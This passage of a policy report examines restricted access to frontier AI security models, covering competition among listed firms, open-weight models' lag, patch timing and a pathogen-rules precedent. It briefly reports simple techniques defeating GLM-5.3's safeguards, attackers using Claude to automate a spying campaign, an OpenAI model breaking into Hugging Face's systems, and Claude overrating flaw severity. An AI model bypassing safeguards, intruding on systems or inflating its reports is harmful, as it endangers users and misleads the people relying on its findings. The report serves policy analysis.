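No published figure shows how much American work moved to Kimi K3, but the broader shift to Chinese models started well before its launch. In March, Chinese models handled more of US companies' OpenRouter tokens than American models for the first time, and by July their share was about 58%, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. DeepSeek was the most popular supplier. One American start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. DeepSeek still had the two most used models on OpenRouter in late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese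 LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

More open-weight models came out in the fall. The Paris company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. Both releases are too recent to have changed market shares much, and Amazon is not a typical newcomer, since it was one of Glasswing's launch partners.

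### Did the exemption favor open models?

The rise of open models came too early for the White House's exemption to have caused it. Closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in the third week of January to 23% in the week of July 20, before officials finished the framework on August 1. Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter every week since about the beginning of May, a month before Trump signed the order. Price is a better explanation for the shift. Use of the four American developers' closed models still nearly tripled between January and July, even as their share fell.

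The restrictions on closed models may have slightly increased the use of open ones. In the first week of July, when GPT-5.6 was available only to approved customers and Fable 5 was just returning, the Chinese share of US companies' tokens briefly rose to 63%. But many American offices close for the July 4 holiday, and a single week's figure is weak evidence.

It is unclear how long the exemption will last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reported in August that officials were thinking of ending it. Many of the companies that open models undercut don't want a general ban. According to Taboga, a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, signed an open letter in July about the harm blanket bans on Chinese models could do.

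### Who got in first, and for how long

Anthropic has named 13 members of Project Glasswing, including itself and IBM, which joined in May. Six are mainly software, cloud or device companies, three make chips or network equipment, two sell security software, one is a bank (JPMorganChase) and one is a nonprofit (the Linux Foundation). All are headquartered in the United States, and none is a start-up in the usual sense. The roughly 190 organizations that Anthropic has not named may well include smaller ones.

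The labs' commercial interests probably influenced their lists even before officials were involved. Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major business customers, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

| Model | Who had it first | How long others waited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 7 | 12 named partners and more than 40 others, then IBM and about 150 more | About nine weeks, for a public version that withholds risky security help |
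| GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 26 | About 20 organizations that the White House had approved | About two weeks, until officials approved a broad launch |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, from August | Customers that OpenAI had approved | Still waiting; a successor for approved customers came after about three months |

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, passed risky security questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this would affect some legitimate work too. A company writing accounting software therefore caught up with Glasswing's members after about nine weeks, but a security firm outside the program did not.

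Some security firms had another option much sooner, because OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders on May 7, a month after Glasswing's launch. A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Applicants had to be responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, so a young firm whose customers were mostly shops or restaurants would probably not have qualified.

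The state-endorsed head start was therefore the shortest, at two weeks. That is too little time to build much of a product lead, though it could matter to a firm bidding for a large contract that month. The companies' own tiers have lasted far longer. Organizations spent the two months after Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic for access, and Anthropic didn't open tiers that security teams could apply to until October.

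### The firms left off the lists

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of listed against unlisted firms. Its main comparison is with Chinese firms, which reveals little about competition at home. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China that were not members at the launch:

- nine security vendors
- six software and platform companies
- six chip and networking companies
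- five banks

By the end of May, Glasswing firms' disclosures of software flaws had grown about 40% more than those of these 26 firms. Compared with Chinese firms through September, they had grown about 120% more. The 40% estimate rests on only two months of data, and its margin of error runs from a slight fall to a doubling. Mosk ended the comparison with the 26 firms in May because some of them may have been among the 150 unnamed organizations that Anthropic added on June 2. Disclosures by the 26 rose after that date by about a third relative to Chinese and Russian firms, but that could be chance.

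Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily win a company more business. Customers should prefer a product whose maker has found and fixed its flaws, but some may take a long list of disclosures as a sign of poor quality. The 26 firms are also large, and the study has no group of start-ups. It doesn't report results for banks separately, so it doesn't show whether JPMorganChase gained anything over its rivals.

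Mosk does have evidence on one group of small competitors, independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products and often earn bounties for them. They couldn't use Mythos, and the Glasswing firms' own teams were now using it to search the same code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams with at least one credited discovery in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and they were no more likely to stop work altogether.

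Newcomers did better than the established researchers. The number of flaws in Glasswing products found only by newcomers quadrupled, although newcomers had no models better than the public ones. Access to Mythos evidently wasn't needed to enter this business. But Mosk doesn't measure what the researchers earned, and some of the established researchers' decline may have started before the launch.

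Share prices are weaker evidence. CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% and Palo Alto Networks' nearly 5% when Anthropic named them as partners, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. In late March, when news of Mythos first came out, they had fallen 7% and 6% in a day. Ignoring other days, the two moves together left each company's shares about 1% lower. Investors may have been relieved that Mythos would be a tool for these companies rather than a rival, without expecting them to profit from the exclusion of others. A proper study would subtract the same-day change in the shares of similar companies that Anthropic left out, but nobody appears to have published one.

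Investors expected some unlisted firms to suffer. The investment newsletter FundaAI recommended caution about Qualys, Tenable and Rapid7, which sell tools that scan for known flaws. Four of the five large companies it preferred were Glasswing partners. It advised caution because AI models could turn basic scanning into a cheap commodity, which would hurt the scanning companies even if every firm had Mythos.

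Start-ups have complained about unpredictable access, but none appears to have identified a contract it lost to a competitor on an approved list. Founders may be reluctant to admit such a loss while they are raising money or hoping to get onto a list.

### The government market

In defense, the evidence so far suggests that the tiers have not entrenched the leading AI developers. The Pentagon left Anthropic, one of those developers, off its list of AI partners. ASIS, an association of security managers, described the Pentagon's supply chain risk label as on hold in April. But according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*, a federal appeals court ruled on April 8 that the government could use the label while Anthropic's lawsuit continued.

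The dispute helped newer companies. The Pentagon cut approval time for AI systems on classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. One of its new partners was Reflection AI, a little-known start-up that had raised $2 billion. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at one of the start-up's venture capital backers. The Pentagon may have chosen the company on merit, but the case fits the critics' worry about favoritism better than their worry about entrenchment.

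### What allies did

When a directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June, allied governments mostly responded by asking for access. At the G7 summit that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led talks about giving other countries more access to advanced models. Leaders discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, but knew they couldn't ignore the best models, according to Axios.

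The European Commission said around the start of July that it wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. It said it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, so its immediate substitute for one American model was another American model. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to have a say in the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that could win customers from American rivals, expected governments to work with US technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

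Chinese models are a less obvious alternative for allied governments than for private companies, which are free to switch in most countries. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Analysts at the risk consultancy RANE warned in June that limits on American models could help Chinese developers win foreign sales. Dean Ball told Axios that the sudden withdrawal made the administration's program for exporting American AI look irrelevant to its own officials.

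No published sales figures show that foreign customers left American developers because of the restrictions. OpenRouter's figures can't settle whether they did, since price was already drawing customers to Chinese models. The access cut was also short, with Fable 5 back on sale around the start of July. Glasswing's expansion to organizations in more than 15 countries went ahead.

### What data would show entrenchment

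The lists mostly contain firms that were already large and successful, so they would probably have kept winning customers without early access. The best model also changes every few weeks, and many members' names are secret. If a listed firm's sales rise, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the cause was early access, a better general model or the firm's reputation.

Contract records would help measure the effect of being listed. Suppose, with invented figures, that listed and unlisted security firms each won 30% of their bids before the lists existed, and that a year later listed firms win 40% and unlisted ones 27%. The 13-point gap would be a first estimate of the effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have kept winning at the same rate. Independent tests could compare the firms' products in the same way, for example by counting how many planted flaws each one found before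 and after a new model's release.

Anthropic's October tiers make a better study possible, because security teams now apply to join them. Researchers could compare firms that barely qualified with firms that barely missed, as Howell and colleagues did with Air Force research awards. They would need the applications, decisions and dates, which Anthropic has not published. OpenAI could provide the same records for Daybreak. To study the state-endorsed tiers, researchers would also need to know which names officials added or removed, which only the developers and the White House know.

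## How much security restricted access buys, and for how long

The security case for access tiers depends on what defenders do with their head start. Anthropic has published the fullest public record of their progress, a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. OpenAI appears to have published no comparable count for Daybreak.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity grades, according to Anthropic's first progress report. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

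Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (about 420), according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The restricted model explains only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the developers' better techniques for steering models and filtering out false alarms.

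KIberblick, a German AI news site, points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can't count most partners' repairs because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products quietly. Repairs to open-source projects are easier to count because the projects publish their code and fixes. Anthropic (2026) published these figures for November 2. They include flaws found by its other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

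| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and less than 2% of those its models flagged.

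The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, and just 15 since early September, while Anthropic's models flagged almost 12,000 more possible flaws. KIberblick found that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the larger count at 421 in early September, so maintainers released about 208 fixes in roughly two months, not 15.

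At about 100 repairs a month, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would still take more than three and a half years. The pace may improve, since Anthropic sent many of those reports only this fall.

Many of the flaws are also less serious than the models' ratings suggest. Garrity reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real, but those firms had checked only 17% of all findings. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

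In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by listing a digital fingerprint of each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the company hasn't altered them. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real.

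Companies that searched their own code repaired flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool, business customers used it to repair over 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so defenders with enough staff could repair many flaws without Mythos Preview.

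### How long the ability stays scarce

A head start lasts until attackers get an equally capable model, most likely an open-weight one. Three organizations have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones: the UK's AISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center CAISI, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
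|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The Chinese company Z.ai makes both GLM models. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tests of a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI thinks the gap is narrowing because it measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate makes that less certain.

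Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, in which case the shorter estimate exaggerates how quickly open models catch up.

These averages don't show how long it takes to match a sudden jump in capability like Mythos Preview's. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and promised to release its parameters two weeks later. On that schedule, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted less than five months.

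Epoch AI's measurement suggests a longer lead. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The two accounts may still be compatible, because Epoch AI's measurement combines many hacking tests, while Anthropic was describing the ability to build a complete exploit.

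Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of writing exploits. A high ranking for general ability doesn't guarantee skill at hacking. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that unsettled investors in July, did much worse than the newest closed models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

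Z.ai ran its own small access tier, giving selected security partners GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay, but the model's safeguards were weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI's long simulated attack cost roughly $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

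### How many repairs fit into a head start

The value of a head start depends on how many repairs reach users before it ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws at once and that attackers can find the same flaws as soon as an open-weight model matches it. Users take one month to install each patch. If the lag is L months and developers repair r flaws a month, the number of flaws they close in time is

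r × (L − 1)

up to the full 1,000.

| Lag | Time for repairs | Closed in time at 50 repairs a month | Closed in time at 200 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 9 months | 450 | 1,000 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 300 | 1,000 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 150 | 600 |

Shortening the lag from ten months to four cuts it by 60%, but it cuts the time for repairs by two-thirds, from nine months to three, because users still take a month to install patches. If users took three months, the time for repairs would fall from seven months to one. For the slow developers, repairing 100 flaws a month instead of 50 does as much good as lengthening the lag from four months to seven, without restricting anyone's access to the model.

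The example is pessimistic in one way, because attackers with a new model also need time to search, and developers can repair the worst flaws first. But the software industry's disclosure customs take up much of a short lag. Under the 90-day convention, which Anthropic follows, a flaw patched in time stays private for about 45 days after the patch, so one patched on day 89 could stay private until day 134. If the lag is four months, attackers with an open-weight model could start looking for the flaw almost two weeks before it becomes public.

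Even an open-weight model can now turn a published security fix into an attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 in computing each. The fastest took 12 hours.

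Preparing the Firefox experiments cost over $100,000, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. Mozilla's large clean-up in April had therefore missed at least one flaw that a cheaper model could find. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, which is quick by past standards but still slower than the attacks.

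### Would restriction have stopped known attacks?

People without permission have reportedly used at least one restricted model. Such use does less lasting harm than a leak of the model's parameters, because the developer still runs the model and can close the accounts.

The clearest case of state misuse involved a model on general sale. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude to split complex attacks into steps and automate 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese government. Restricting only the strongest models would not have stopped the campaign, because the attackers used an ordinary one. Stricter checks on all customers might have stopped it, but a developer would have to screen far more people, and a state can supply convincing false identities.

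Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could see how customers were using Claude. If the same group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would see what it was doing. Restricting closed models could therefore push skilled attackers toward models that nobody monitors, although it would leave them with weaker models for a few months.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was overstated. But the number should also be low if a program repairs flaws before attackers find them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the flaws with similar ones that nobody repaired early. The Firefox experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it shows only what an attacker could do.

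### Defenders without access

Defenders outside the lists got much less time to prepare. Glasswing's first members got Mythos Preview on April 7. On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that all the company's large business customers could scan their own code with the newer Mythos 5 through Claude Security. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, attackers could download GLM-5.3 about a week later. In that case, a company that first scanned its code with Mythos on August 21 had about a week's head start on attackers, compared with almost five months for a Glasswing member. Both head starts would be longer if GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI's measurements suggest.

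Claude Security doesn't replace Mythos 5 for every defender. Customers see the flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This suits a company repairing its own software, but not a small security firm that tests clients' networks and has to prove that an attacker could get in.

Hospitals and utilities mostly depend on their suppliers to find flaws. Anthropic plans to reach these organizations by building Mythos 5 into security products they already use, so a hospital whose supplier is not a partner would have to switch suppliers or wait.

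Volunteer maintainers of open-source software have a different burden because they must check what other people's models find. The developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and only one was a real vulnerability, a minor one. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has made public, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to judge nine, according to VulnCheck. Since October 26, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can read those reports too, so the overload has removed some of the secrecy that protected users while maintainers worked on a fix.

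Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down. It has given $4 million to open-source security groups and promised $35 million in credits for its models. Credits help projects that lack computing power, but not those that lack only people. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn praises Glasswing and Daybreak but notes that both have since become commercial products.

A small team can get good results if it checks its findings before reporting them. KIberblick uses AI to search for flaws in open-source software and has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them, and KIberblick credits this result to its checking rather than the model. These are KIberblick's own figures, and a team with 120 flaws can give each one far more attention than Anthropic can give each of 38,000.

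Some excluded defenders can also turn to open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What the pathogen rules cost researchers

Nobody appears to have measured how much work defenders lose when they can't use a restricted model. The closest precedent with measurements is the American system for controlling dangerous germs and toxins. In 1996, Congress ordered health officials to list these agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. After the anthrax mailings in the fall of 2001, Congress restricted who could access the listed agents, and a 2002 law strengthened oversight further, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

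These germs are dual-use too, because scientists need them to develop vaccines and treatments. The scientists Casadevall and Relman warned that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable, according to *Pathogen Security*, a review of the system.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested that worry in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*. They compared papers on two listed agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, from before and after 2002. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not on the list. They also recorded who wrote the papers and which institutions worked together.

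After 2002, more scientists published more papers on the two listed agents, newcomers kept entering the field, and more institutions collaborated. The work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, the outcome critics of AI tiers fear. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the control.

The largest effect was on cost. Research on the listed agents became about two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of US research funding.

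The rules may not explain all of that increase. The government spent heavily on defense against biological weapons after the 2001 attacks, and much of that money went to new laboratories and staff that would take years to produce papers. Research on the control bacterium received no similar increase in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The extra money probably also hid some of the harm, because research might have shrunk under the same rules with the old budgets. Paper counts also don't measure whether the research was useful or whether the rules prevented an attack.

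A small security firm would feel a similar rise in costs more sharply than these laboratories did, because no government grant would cover it.
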